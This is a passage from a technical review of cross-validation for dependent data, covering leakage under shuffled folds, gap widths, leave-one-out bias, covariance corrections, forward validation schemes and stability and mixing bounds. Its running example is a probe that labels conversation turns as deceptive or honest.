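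| Leave-cluster-out, 20 clusters of 5 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 20 |

### Measuring skill on pure noise

Li tested how much apparent skill leakage can create when there is nothing to predict. The data are 3,000 independent random returns. Each label is the sum of the next 20 returns, so the labels overlap. The features are four moving averages of past returns, with half-lives of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. The model finds the training case with the most similar features and copies its label. Its score is the correlation between predicted and actual labels, averaged over eight simulated series. The true correlation is zero.

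Shuffled 5-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of +0.32. Contiguous 5-fold cross-validation gave +0.004, and deleting 20 points on each side of the test fold gave 0.000, each with a standard error of 0.012. Two schemes that test only on later data gave +0.017 and +0.044, both less than two standard errors from zero.

The moving averages change slowly, so the point most similar to a given point in its features is often its neighbour in time, with a nearly identical label. After shuffling, about 96% of test points have at least one adjacent point in the training data. With contiguous folds, only about 5% of test points are close enough to a training point for their labels to share any returns.

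Li also removed a gap of varying width on each side of every test point:

| Gap on each side | Reported correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 12 | below 0.01 |
| 14 or more | about 0 |

The false skill disappears at a gap of 14, although labels 15 steps apart still share five returns. Once the closest neighbours are removed from the training set, the training points with the most similar features increasingly come from unrelated parts of the series. A learner that was better at finding the remaining neighbours might still show false skill, so a gap of 20 is safer for these labels.

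A nearest-neighbour model is about as sensitive to leakage as a model can be. A linear regression on the same four features has only five coefficients, so it could copy much less of the training data. The good result for contiguous folds also depends on their length, since each fold of 600 points was 30 times as long as the overlap between labels. If the record had only 100 points, no test point in the three middle folds would be more than 10 steps from the training data. Contiguous folds without a gap therefore offer much less protection on a small dataset than they did in this experiment.

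### How wide to make the gap

Li recommends a gap as long as the label plus two to three times the memory of the process, so that the features and labels on either side are nearly unrelated. Li measures memory by the decay time in the proofs, but by the half-life, which is shorter, in the practical advice. For φ = 0.8 and labels that don't overlap, the decay time gives a gap of 9 to 13 steps and the half-life gives one of 6 to 9. The autocorrelation is still 0.26 after 6 steps and about 0.05 after 13, so the decay time seems the better choice.

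Even that may be too little for some purposes. In the easier case that Hall and colleagues simulated, the decay time was 5 steps and the gaps that worked were 40 to 60 steps. They were comparing smoothing windows with similar true errors, where a small leftover covariance can probably change which window appears best. Detecting whether a model has any skill needs less precision.

For spatial data, the guide *h block crossvalidation* describes two methods by Trachsel and Telford for choosing h, and illustrates them with a model of North Atlantic temperatures. The first method increases h until the cross-validated error equals the error on a test set from far away. This needs an independent test set, which an evaluator with little data seldom has. The second plots the difference between the model's errors at two locations against the distance between those locations, and sets h to the distance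 at which the difference stops growing.

If the record is too short to estimate the correlation well, a fixed gap may be good enough. Carmack and colleagues included a method that omits neighbours within three steps, and it sometimes beat methods that estimated the correlation. With 75 points, their preferred method could overestimate the correlation and smooth too much. But in their most strongly correlated series (φ = 0.9), values four steps apart still had a correlation of about 0.66, so a gap of three removed only part of the dependence.

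### When the gap is as long as a fold

Widening the gap leaves less data for training. With 100 points in five contiguous folds, a gap of 10 points on each side of a middle test fold leaves 60 points for training. A gap of 20, the length of a fold, leaves 40, and a gap of 40 leaves none when the central fold is tested. With wide gaps, the models being scored are trained on much less data than the final model will have, and those data are further in time from the test points. Li points out that if the dependence lasts as long as a fold, the evaluator must either keep the leak or delete most of the training data.

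Li suggests using fewer folds when the deleted points, added up over all folds, are a large share of the record. This reduces the total number of deletions but leaves less data for each fit. In a record of 100 points with a gap of 10 on each side of the test block, 5 folds leave 60 points for fitting, 10 folds leave 70 and 20 folds leave 75. Someone short of training data is better off with more and smaller test blocks, if the extra fits don't take too long.

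Longer test blocks are useful when the model will have to forecast at a range of distances beyond its data. For forecasts of up to 20 steps, a block of 20 test points lets the evaluator plot the error against the distance from the training data, whereas h-block tests every point at the same distance.

### How leave-one-out can rank every case wrongly

Leave-one-out has another fault in small samples, even when the observations are independent. Suppose there are 10 positive and 10 negative cases, and a model ignores its inputs and always predicts the base rate, the share of positives in its training data. It predicts 0.474 (9/19) when a positive case is left out and 0.526 (10/19) when a negative case is left out.

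Every positive case therefore gets a lower score than every negative one, so the area under the curve is 0 instead of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, all 20 yes-or-no predictions are wrong. The rainfall example had a correlation of −1 for the same reason, since removing a case shifts the training mean away from it.

Tippett notes that the problem would disappear if the mean didn't change. In a classification task, leaving out one positive and one negative case together keeps the mean constant. Nine of the remaining 18 cases are then positive, so every prediction is 0.5 and all cases tie in the ranking. Another remedy is to calculate the area under the curve separately within each fold, where a base-rate model gives every case the same score. This works only if each fold contains both kinds of case.

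For a series of quantities in a 30-year record, Tippett found some benefit in leaving out more years and predicting the middle one. If the years are independent, leaving out k years gives a false correlation of roughly −1/√k, which shrinks from −1 for k = 1 to −0.58 for k = 3 and −0.26 for k = 15. Leaving out more years also makes the mean noisier, so the expected squared error rises from about 3% above the variance of the series for k = 1 to about 7% above it for k = 15.

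Leaving out whole clusters can make the fault worse. Suppose the 20 cases come from four conversations of five turns, two entirely deceptive and two entirely honest. Leaving out a deceptive conversation lowers the share of deceptive turns in the training data to one third, and leaving out an honest one raises it to two thirds. A shift that large could easily hide a real but weak signal. An evaluator who finds an area under the curve well below 0.5 should check for this shift before concluding that the classifier has learned the signal backwards. Leaving out one conversation of each kind at the same time removes the shift.

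### When blocking is too pessimistic

Leaving out blocks and gaps measures how well a model does far from its training data, which is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. A weather service may want to estimate temperatures between its stations, and a shop may want to predict an existing customer's next purchase. In both cases the deployed model will have closely related data, so removing such data from the fit during validation will overstate the error.

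According to Rabinowicz and Rosset's criterion, ordinary cross-validation is unbiased, apart from the effect of a slightly smaller training set, when held-out cases have the same statistical relationship to their training data as future cases will have to the deployed model's training data. Correlation in the data does not by itself violate this criterion, and they criticise earlier authors for treating it as a reason to avoid ordinary cross-validation altogether. The weather stations meet the criterion if the new locations are scattered over the region in the same way as the old ones. They do not meet it if the service uses this year's readings to map next year's temperatures, because readings from the same year are more alike than readings from different years.

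They also object to h-block where ordinary cross-validation does fail. It throws away training data, and blocks at the edge of a map turn an ordinary prediction into an extrapolation that nobody needs. They prefer to keep the ordinary splits and correct the result:

corrected error = cross-validation error + 2 × (C_cv − C_use).

Here C_cv is the average covariance between held-out predictions and their outcomes, and C_use is the same covariance for the predictions the model will make in use. In the example at the start of this section, the two-neighbour average had a leave-one-out error of 0.22 and a C_cv of 0.8. For fresh measurements with unrelated noise, C_use is zero and the corrected error is 0.22 + 1.6 = 1.82, which is the correct value. For filling in missing measurements, C_use is also 0.8, so no correction is needed.

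This formula requires the covariances between all the outcomes, which the evaluator usually has to estimate. Rabinowicz and Rosset simulated 400 observations in eight large clusters, each containing five smaller ones, and estimated how well a model would predict observations from new clusters. The true error was 60.0. The corrected estimate averaged about 60.1 whether they knew the variances or estimated them, while the ordinary estimate was too low. But the corrected estimate had a standard deviation of 12 to 13, so a single estimate could easily be off by a fifth.

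They also applied it to shop records from Black Friday. They fitted three models to the transactions of 100 customers, tested them on 900 other customers, and repeated this 50 times. The best model for new customers used only the product category. This model scored best on the corrected estimate, but ordinary cross-validation gave a better score to a model that also used details such as age and gender. Those details probably helped the model to recognise customers whose other purchases were in the training data, which doesn't help with new customers.

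The correction applies in fewer cases than blocking. It works for models, such as linear regression, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes, and it assumes that new cases come from the same overall distribution as the old ones. It also assumes that the inputs are independent draws and only the outcomes are correlated. Activations that a probe reads from one conversation violate this assumption because they resemble each other. It is unclear how much that matters, because the correction still worked in the simulation with 400 observations, where some inputs also had a component shared within each cluster.

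*Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) extends the method to other models, including neural networks. It shows that the criterion holds for any loss and derives a correction for several common ones. For the share of wrong yes-or-no answers, the correction is again twice the difference between the two covariances. For example, if the covariance between a probe's held-out flags and the true labels is 0.15 under shuffled cross-validation but would be 0.10 in new conversations, the reported error rate is 10 percentage points too low.

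Finding that second covariance is the hard part. Yuval and Rosset's general method fits a statistical model of how the clusters differ, simulates new datasets from it and repeats the whole procedure on each one. They say this can take too much computation in realistic cases, and offer approximations that need more assumptions. An evaluator with four templates has very little data for estimating how templates differ, so the correction would depend mostly on those assumptions.

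### Matching the group to the task

Leave-group-out addresses the concern about pessimism by letting the evaluator choose what to remove for each test point. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* describes a version that builds the groups automatically. This version uses a fitted model to calculate how strongly each observation is correlated with the test point, then removes the observations at the m highest levels of correlation. The paper suggests m = 3 if nobody knows how far the model will have to extrapolate. In a first-order autoregression, this removes the test point and two neighbours on each side.

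The paper tests the idea on 2,000 simulated temperatures that depend on solar radiation. One model predicts temperature from a distorted measurement of the radiation, and the other uses only the autocorrelation of the temperatures themselves. The mean squared errors were:

| Model | Leave-one-out | Leave-group-out, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.116 | 0.303 |

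Leave-one-out slightly favours the autocorrelation model, which is the right choice for filling in a missing value. Leave-group-out favours the radiation model, which forecasts better. In the paper's forecasts of the next 100 steps from 500 different starting points, the radiation model had a mean absolute error of 0.30, compared with 0.65 for the autocorrelation model. However, the radiation model had the advantage of using radiation measurements from the period it was forecasting.

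The automatic groups ranked the models correctly but underestimated the error. A mean squared error of 0.303 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.55, while the autocorrelation model's actual forecasts missed by 0.80. Removing two neighbours on each side tests the model three steps from its data, but the forecasts went up to 100 steps ahead. An evaluator who knows the real forecast distance should use it to set the group.

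For the invented probe, the choice depends on how the team will use it. If people will label some turns of each conversation and the probe will label the others, shuffled cross-validation on single turns is fair, provided people label a similar share. If the probe will meet new conversations written from the same four templates, the team should leave out whole conversations. If it will meet new templates, they should leave out all ten conversations of one template at a time, which leaves 900 turns for each fit and gives only four error rates to average.

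## Testing only on data later than the training data

Even with gaps around the test block, every fit in contiguous K-fold cross-validation except the last uses data from after the test period, which a forecaster never has. Forward validation trains the model only on observations that precede the test data. This leaves fewer points to test on, less data to train on, or both. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends mainly on how much the process changes over time.

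### Hold-outs and moving windows

The simplest forward scheme is the last-block hold-out. With 100 points, an evaluator might fit a model on the first 80 and test it on the last 20. This requires fitting the model only once, but the result depends heavily on what happened during those 20 steps.

An expanding window spreads testing over several blocks. The evaluator fits on points 1 to 50 and tests on 51 to 60, then fits on 1 to 60 and tests on 61 to 70, and continues through the last block, 91 to 100. A rolling window uses the same test blocks but drops the oldest points as it moves forward, so the model trains on points 1 to 50, then 11 to 60, and so on, always on 50 points. People also call these schemes walk-forward validation or, in work on data streams, prequential evaluation.

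The choice between an expanding and a rolling window should depend on how the team will train the model in practice. If the final model will learn from the whole record, the expanding window is closer to that procedure. If the team plans to refit regularly on the latest 50 points because older data go stale, the rolling window tests that plan.

When labels depend on later data, forward testing still requires purging the last few training points before each test block, because their labels are not yet known when the first forecast is due.

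### Leave-future-out cross-validation

Leave-future-out cross-validation uses a training window that grows by one observation at a time. The evaluator chooses a minimum number of observations, L, fits the model on the first L and predicts the next one. The evaluator then adds that observation to the training data and repeats the process until the end of the record. The model can also predict several observations ahead at each step.

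This requires a great many fits, which is a particular problem for Bayesian models. Fitting one of these produces a probability distribution over the model's parameters, usually in the form of thousands of random draws, and a single fit can be slow. In 2020 Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari published an approximation that avoids most of the refitting. Their guide for Stan, a software platform for Bayesian statistics, gives the steps:

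1. Fit the model to the first L observations and predict the next one by averaging over the draws.
2. Move forward one observation without refitting. Weight each draw by how probable its parameter values make the observations that have arrived since the last fit. A draw that makes them twice as probable as another gets twice the weight.
3. Smooth the largest weights by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to them. Its shape parameter, k, is high when a few draws carry most of the weight.
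4. If k is at most 0.7, use the weighted draws to predict the next observation. If k is above 0.7, the old fit is too far out of date, so refit on all the observations so far and start new weights from there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the record ends.

The guide applies this to the water level of Lake Huron, measured once a year from 1875 to 1972. The model predicts each year's level from the previous four. With L set to 20, the 98 measurements leave 78 to predict. The score for each prediction is the logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the observed level, and a higher sum of these scores is better.

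Exact leave-future-out took 78 fits and gave a total of −92.31. The approximation took two fits, at observations 20 and 54, and gave −92.44. The two methods differed by at most 0.08 on any single prediction.

Leave-one-out gave a better total for the same 78 years, −88.68, partly because it also trained on later years and partly because its training sets were usually larger. It always trained on 97 years, while leave-future-out trained on between 20 and 97. The difference is small. Leave-one-out gave the typical observed level a probability density only about 5% higher.

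The approximation was less accurate for predictions of four years at a time, giving a total of −409.08 when the exact total was −405.52. That error is about as large as the difference between leave-one-out and leave-future-out in the one-year case. An evaluator who needs longer forecasts should therefore check some of the approximate scores against exact refits. The method also needs draws from a Bayesian fit, so it doesn't help with a random forest or an ordinary neural network.

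### Why forward testing has to give something up

Ideally, every fit would use most of the record, the tests would cover most of the record, and no model would train on the future. Li proved that these three aims conflict for any way of splitting the data. Define three shares of the record:

- **a** is the size of the smallest training set.
- **b** is the share of points that are tested at least once.
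- **f** measures the use of future data. For each fit, count the training points that come after its first test point. The largest of these counts, divided by the length of the record, is f.

Then

a + b ≤ 1 + f.

The proof is by counting. Let the record have n points, and let p be the position of the earliest point used to test any fit. The p − 1 points before it are all untested. Since bn points are tested, p − 1 is at most n − bn.

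A fit that tests *p* trains on at least *an* points, of which at most *p* − 1 come before *p*. The rest, at least *an* − (*p* − 1), come after *p* and count as future data. The largest possible value of *p* − 1 is *n* − *bn*, so *fn* ≥ *an* − (*n* − *bn*). Dividing by *n* gives *f* ≥ *a* + *b* − 1, which is the inequality.

A forward scheme has f = 0, so a + b can be at most 1. The expanding window above reaches this limit. It tests the last 50 of 100 points in five blocks, with training sets of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, so a and b are both 0.5. Contiguous 5-fold cross-validation has a = 0.8 and b = 1, so f must be at least 0.8, and it is exactly 0.8 because the model tested on the first 20 points is trained on the 80 that follow.

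Future data also can't all be far from the test points. If a fit uses 80 of 100 points, and some of them come after the first test point, the next training point is at most 20 steps after that test point. This is because the test point and every point between the two are among the 20 that the fit doesn't use.

Training on future data isn't harmful in itself. In Li's experiment on pure noise, contiguous folds used as much future data as shuffled ones and showed almost no false skill. For a stationary series whose autocorrelation decays quickly, leaving a gap between the training and test data solves most of the problem. A gap can't help with drift, because training on both sides of a test period exposes the model to that period's conditions, which a real forecaster would not yet have seen.

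The smallest training set is a rather harsh measure, since later fits have more data. In the example with five blocks, the mean training size is 70. Testing the last 50 points as a single block would leave it at 50, and refitting after every point would raise it only to 74.5. For m equal blocks, Li shows that the mean share of the record used for training can be at most

1 − b(m + 1)/(2m).

If an evaluator tested all 100 points in ten consecutive blocks, training only on the points before each block, the first block would have no training data and the mean training size would be 45 points.

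### Two costs that grow in short records

Early fits in a forward scheme are trained on less data than the final model, so they usually predict worse and the average error comes out too high. Starting the tests later reduces this bias but leaves fewer test points, which makes the average less precise. Li proves that for a stationary series, under fairly mild assumptions about how the model improves with data, no starting point removes both the bias and the imprecision.

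Linear regression illustrates how much the length of the record matters. Suppose the model has five Gaussian features and no intercept, the observations are independent, and the noise has variance σ². After training on m cases, its expected squared error on a new case is σ² × [1 + 5/(m − 6)]. The table compares this error, averaged over five forward blocks, with the error of a model trained on the whole record. The standard errors are rough because they treat the prediction errors as independent Gaussian values with equal variance.

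| Length of record | Points tested | Training sizes | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Last 10 | 10 to 18 | +27% | 45% |
| 20 | Last 5 | 15 to 19 | +8% | 63% |
| 200 | Last 100 | 100 to 180 | +1.3% | 14% |
| 200 | Last 50 | 150 to 190 | +0.5% | 20% |

With 200 points, the evaluator can test on half of the record with almost no added bias, but with 20 points every split is bad. Autocorrelation makes the problem worse. If the prediction errors follow a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.8, ten squared errors carry less information than three independent ones, and the standard error in the first row rises from 45% to about 85%.

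An error estimate that is too high can lead to the wrong choice of model. In the first row, the regression's average error in the forward tests is 1.73σ², while the version fitted to all 20 points has an expected error of 1.36σ². A fixed rule with an error of 1.5σ² would, on average, score better than the regression in the tests but do worse in use. Li warns that small training sets favour simple models in this way, and recommends reporting each block's error against its training size instead of a single average. With a long record, the resulting curve may show whether the error is still falling, but with two test points per block it would be mostly noise.

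Untested periods are a further risk. Suppose an evaluator wants the average error rate over the whole record but tests only the second half, and the error rate in the first half could be 20 percentage points higher without changing the test results. By Li's bound, any estimate of that average must then have an expected error of at least 5 points in one of the two cases. This matters to a forecaster if the conditions of the first half might return.

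### A comparison on 174 real series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, studied which of these drawbacks matters most in practice, using 174 series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology. They used the first 70% of each series to estimate a model's error with 11 schemes. They then refitted the model on all of that 70% and measured its actual error on the remaining 30%. A statistical test classed 97 of the series as stationary and 77 as non-stationary.

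Contiguous 10-fold cross-validation had the best average rank on the stationary series. On the non-stationary series, repeated hold-out ranked best, followed by contiguous cross-validation with and without gaps. Repeated hold-out picks ten random dates, trains on the 60% of available points just before each date and tests on the 10% that follow. It beat a single last-block hold-out on both kinds of series. Shuffled cross-validation did badly on both and ranked last on the non-stationary series.

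Most schemes overestimated the error, as expected with smaller training sets. Shuffled cross-validation tended to underestimate it, as leakage would cause it to. However, the ranking varied widely between series, and average ranks don't show how much less accurate the second-best scheme is than the best.

The result is also less settled for stationary series than for non-stationary ones. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) used 62 series in an earlier preprint of the study. Hold-outs again did best on the non-stationary series, but shuffled cross-validation ranked first on the stationary ones.

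To test whether series length mattered, Cerqueira and colleagues cut 90 of the series to 1,000 points and repeated the comparison with estimates from the first 100 points, the first 200 and so on. The ranking hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring for moderately short records. But 100 points is still far more than the 20 winters in a typical set of seasonal hindcasts, and the test pooled stationary and non-stationary series.

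### Eight schemes under controlled drift

With real data, nobody knows exactly how the process changed. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) therefore used simulated autoregressions that changed in known ways. Each series had 10,000 points. Eight validation schemes estimated a model's error from the first 8,000, and the last 2,000 gave its actual error. Schnaubelt repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of change, with a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network.

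The table gives results for linear regression under five of the schemes. Each number is the typical difference between the estimated and the actual error (the square root of Schnaubelt's mean squared difference), in percentage points of unexplained variance. The rolling-origin scheme fits on a growing stretch of data and tests each fit on everything after it, so it tests on recent points several times.

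| What changed | Shuffled 10-fold | Contiguous 10-fold | Expanding window | Rolling origin | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Coefficients shrank steadily by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients jumped at random | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Coefficients rose and fell in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Mean jumped at random | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
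| Noise variance fell by 99% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Forward testing clearly works best when the relationship between past and future values changes permanently. Contiguous cross-validation does slightly better when nothing changes, when the changes are cyclical, or when only the noise changes. If the mean jumps, contiguous folds and expanding windows do about equally well, and shuffling does much worse.

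Schnaubelt explains the pattern as a trade-off. A larger training set reduces the noise in the fitted coefficients, which favours cross-validation. But if the true coefficients drift, they cause an error that grows with the time between training and test data, and forward schemes keep that time shorter.

For the steadily shrinking coefficients, a simpler explanation seems to be that forward testing helps mostly because it tests on recent data. The series becomes harder to predict as its coefficients shrink, so older test points are easier to predict. The final 2,000 points, which the test points were meant to represent, are centred 90% of the way through the series. The test points are centred at 40% for contiguous cross-validation, 56% for the expanding window and 76% for the last-block hold-out. These schemes underestimated the error by 3.0, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points respectively, almost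 in proportion to the distance between their test points and the final 2,000.

The advantage depends on the size of the drift. As Schnaubelt increased the drift, the error of the cross-validation estimates grew fastest, and under very strong drift the last-block hold-out gave the least variable estimates. The schemes differed less when the model only had to predict whether the series would rise or fall. With steadily shrinking coefficients, the average ranks of the best and worst schemes differed by 0.38 for this task and by 2.52 for predicting the value itself.

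Schnaubelt also tested the schemes on daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015. Forward schemes did best and shuffled cross-validation did worst, and the two differed by around 10% of the estimated error.

The simulations used 8,000 points, and even the smallest forward training set had 3,200. The error added by small training sets was therefore close to its minimum, so these results provide little evidence about records of 20 or 50 points. Schnaubelt's formula suggests that cross-validation should do better relative to forward validation on such short records, because the noise from fitting is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, while the error from drift depends only on how far the coefficients have moved.

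### Choosing a scheme

An evaluator should first consider which data the model will have in use. If it will fill in missing values using data from before and after the gap, forward testing is harder than the real task. If it will forecast, whether to test only on later data depends on whether the process drifts and how long the record is. A record is short for this purpose if the model would still improve noticeably with more data, or if half of the record holds only a few independent losses.

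| Task | Process | Record | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in values | Either | Either | Cross-validation that leaves the same data near each test point as in use |
| Forecasting | Stationary | Short | Contiguous folds with gaps |
| Forecasting | Stationary | Long | Contiguous folds with gaps, or an expanding window if the team wants to rehearse real use |
| Forecasting | Drifting | Long | Several forward test periods |
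| Forecasting | Drifting | Short | Forward tests on the most recent data, with contiguous folds reported alongside |

Judging whether a process drifts is harder than the table implies. Cerqueira and colleagues applied their test of stationarity to series of at least 500 points, and no test can reliably detect a moderate drift in 20 points. For short records, the judgement has to rest on outside knowledge, such as knowing that a sensor was replaced or that users changed their behaviour. Without such knowledge, it seems safer to assume some drift when the forecasts will reach far beyond the record.

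Some data have no meaningful time order. If the team in the invented probe test wrote all 40 conversations in one week, sorting them by date would gain nothing. If the team instead collected conversations every month while the language model was updated several times, testing the probe on the latest month would show how well it works on a new version.

For a short record of a drifting process, no scheme gives a good estimate of error. The forward estimate is noisy and probably too high because its training sets are small, while contiguous folds average over conditions that may not return. If the two estimates differ by less than the standard error of the forward estimate, the evaluator can't tell from the data whether drift matters. A larger difference could still come from the small training sets, which the evaluator can check by repeating the contiguous cross-validation with training sets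 cut to the sizes used in the forward tests.

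## What theory guarantees about the estimate

Theorems about a validation scheme apply to whole classes of data and learners, not just the particular kinds of data used in a simulation. For small samples, however, their guarantees tend to be very weak or to depend on quantities that nobody can measure.

### Unbiased for a smaller training set

If the n cases are independent draws from one distribution and the learner ignores their order, the leave-k-out error is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's average error when trained on n − k cases. *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (Kearns and Ron, 1997) proves this for k = 1, and the same argument works for any k.

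Whichever k cases are held out, the other n − k are an ordinary training set and each held-out case is a fresh draw, so its expected loss is the average error at training size n − k. The scores depend on one another because their training sets overlap, but the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when its terms are dependent, so the average score has the same expected value.

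The smaller training set usually makes little difference. For the linear regression with five features described earlier, leave-one-out on 50 cases overstates the error of the model trained on all 50 by 0.2%, and 5-fold cross-validation overstates it by 3%. With 20 cases, the figures are 2% and 11%.

The argument also applies to clusters. If the 40 conversations in the invented probe test were independent draws, leaving out one conversation at a time would give an unbiased estimate of the error that a probe trained on 39 conversations would make on a new one.

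An unbiased estimate is right on average over many datasets, but it can be badly wrong on every one of them. For example, a learner might count the positive labels in its training set, then predict "positive" for every new case if the count is odd and "negative" if it is even. If the labels are fair coin tosses, its true error rate is always 50%.

The learner predicts "positive" if its training data has an odd number of positives and "negative" if the number is even. When the full dataset has an odd number of positives, leaving out a positive case makes the count even and leaving out a negative case keeps it odd, so every held-out prediction is wrong. When the full dataset has an even number, every held-out prediction is right. The leave-one-out estimate is therefore 0% or 100%, with equal probability, and collecting more data doesn't help.

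### Stable learners

A guarantee for a single dataset has to rule out learners like this one. Theorists usually do so by requiring stability, which means that one training case has little influence on the result. Kearns and Ron compare two versions:

- **Hypothesis stability**, which comes from Devroye and Wagner, requires that adding a training case rarely changes more than a small share of the model's predictions.
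- **Error stability** requires only that adding a case rarely changes the model's true error rate by much.

Hypothesis stability gives a simple bound. Suppose that adding a case changes a share q or more of the predictions with probability at most p. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the leave-one-out estimate differs from the fitted model's true error rate by at most

√([1/(2n) + 3(p + q)] / δ).

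Many learners may not be stable in this sense. Kearns and Ron describe a learner that minimises its training error and chooses between two very different rules with almost the same true error. As data accumulate, it may switch from one rule to the other and change many predictions at once. They add that for neural networks trained by backpropagation, it is far from obvious that anything useful can be proved about hypothesis stability.

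In that example the error rate barely changes when the learner jumps, so error stability is the easier condition to meet, but it isn't sufficient on its own. The odd-even learner has perfect error stability because its error rate is always 50%. Kearns and Ron also require that the leave-one-out estimate rarely falls far below the training error. The odd-even learner doesn't meet this requirement, since its estimate is 0% half the time while its training error stays near 50%.

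With both conditions, they prove that the leave-one-out estimate is not much worse than the training error as a guide to the true error, a modest result they call a sanity check. Their bounds include a term of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, however stable the learner is. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. It is six for a linear classifier with five features and an intercept.

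Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) use a stricter condition, uniform stability, to get a tighter bound. A learner has uniform stability s if changing one training case never changes the loss on any case by more than s. For losses between 0 and M, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, give a bound that reduces to Bousquet and Elisseeff's when the data are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ,

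|true error − training error| ≤ s + (2ns + M) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The proof first limits how much the difference between the true error and the training error can change when one case is changed. The true error changes by at most s, and the training error by at most s + M/n, because the loss on the changed case can itself change by up to M. The difference therefore changes by at most 2s + M/n per case, and a standard inequality for functions of independent cases converts this limit into a bound on the whole difference. Bousquet and Elisseeff also derive bounds for the leave-one-out estimate, using much the same argument.

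### The bounds with 50 cases

Suppose there are 50 cases, the loss runs from 0 to 1, and we want 95% confidence. Suppose also that one case can change at most 1/50 of the predictions, or change the loss by at most 1/50, depending on the bound. For comparison, the last row of the table uses Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model on a separate test set of independent cases.

| Bound | Estimate it applies to | Largest error with 50 cases | Cases needed for ±0.1 |
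|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension bound, linear classifier with five features | Training error | 1.50 | 26,300 |
| Hypothesis stability of 1/n | Leave-one-out | 1.18 | 7,000 |
| Uniform stability of 1/n | Training error | 0.60 | 1,680 |
| Fixed model, separate test set | Test error | 0.19 | 185 |

The first two bounds exceed 1, so they don't constrain an error rate. The third is only slightly more informative, because with a training loss of 0.1, it allows a true loss anywhere from 0 to 0.70.

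Uniform stability also doesn't fit a strict 0–1 loss. On any one case, such a loss either stays the same or changes by 1, so a stability of 1/50 would mean no prediction ever changed. The bound needs a graded loss, such as one minus the probability the classifier assigned to the right label.

A stability of 1/n is also hard to achieve. Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a stability of κ²/(λn) for a support vector machine, a classifier that penalises large coefficients. In the linear case, κ is the maximum length of an input vector and λ is the strength of the penalty. If κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the stability is 10/n and the bound for 50 cases rises to about 4.2.

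The bounds have to hold for every distribution and every learner that meets the condition, including very awkward ones, so the error of cross-validation in a particular case can be smaller than these numbers. With 50 cases, the bounds are mainly useful for identifying which properties of a learner make its estimate trustworthy. How much the estimate actually varies is a separate question that belongs in the discussion of intervals.

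### Mixing, defined

The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that every held-out case is independent of the training data. In a time series this is at best approximately true, and the mixing coefficient β(d) measures the departure from independence.

Consider everything in the series up to time t as the past, and everything from time t + d onwards as the future. The two have a joint distribution. They also have a distribution in which each behaves as before but the two are independent. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. The mixing coefficient is the largest such distance over all times t:

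β(d) = max over t of ‖P(past, future) − P(past) × P(future)‖.

A series is β-mixing if β(d) falls to zero as d grows. The earlier example of a single coin toss recorded forever is not β-mixing. Its past and future agree with probability 1, but would agree with probability 1/2 if they were independent, so β(d) is 1/2 at every distance d.

Now suppose that each day's record copies the previous day's with probability 0.8 and otherwise comes from a fresh toss. After d days, the past determines the record with probability 0.8^d, and β(d) is half of that, which is 0.4 after one day and about 0.05 after ten.

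### Replacing blocks by independent copies

Bin Yu's 1994 work on mixing processes popularized a proof technique that goes back to Bernstein in 1927. The technique takes blocks of a series that are separated by gaps and replaces them with independent blocks. Each new block has the same joint distribution as the one it replaces, so only the dependence between blocks is removed. In the version of Yu's lemma that Mohri and Rostamizadeh use, this replacement changes the expected value of a quantity between 0 and M by at most M × β(gap) for each gap.

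This leads to a bound on leakage. A gap of h points on each side of a single test point leaves three blocks: the training data before the first gap, the test point, and the training data after the second gap. The loss at the test point depends on all three blocks and lies between 0 and M.

1. Replace the later training data with a copy that is independent of the test point and of everything before it. A result called Berbee's lemma shows that the copy can be chosen to differ from the original with probability at most β(h). When it does differ, the loss changes by at most M, so the expected loss changes by at most Mβ(h).
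2. Replace the earlier training data with a copy that is independent of the test point. This again changes the expected loss by at most Mβ(h).
3. The model now faces a test point that is independent of all its training data, which is what a leak-free test would measure.

The leakage is therefore at most 2Mβ(h). Li proves the same result for losses between −M and M, which have twice the range and so twice the bound. The proof doesn't require a stationary series. The bound limits the size of the leakage but doesn't give its direction.

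A gap of h points puts the nearest training point h + 1 steps away, so β(h + 1) would be enough, but using β(h) is simpler and only slightly conservative. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (Koukorinis and Silva, 2026), among others, avoids this off-by-one difference by defining the coefficient by the number of points skipped.

### A gap of 27

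Suppose β(d) = e^(−d/5) and the loss runs from 0 to 1. Keeping the leakage below 0.01 requires 2e^(−h/5) < 0.01, or h > 5 × ln 200 ≈ 26.5, so the gap h must be at least 27 points.

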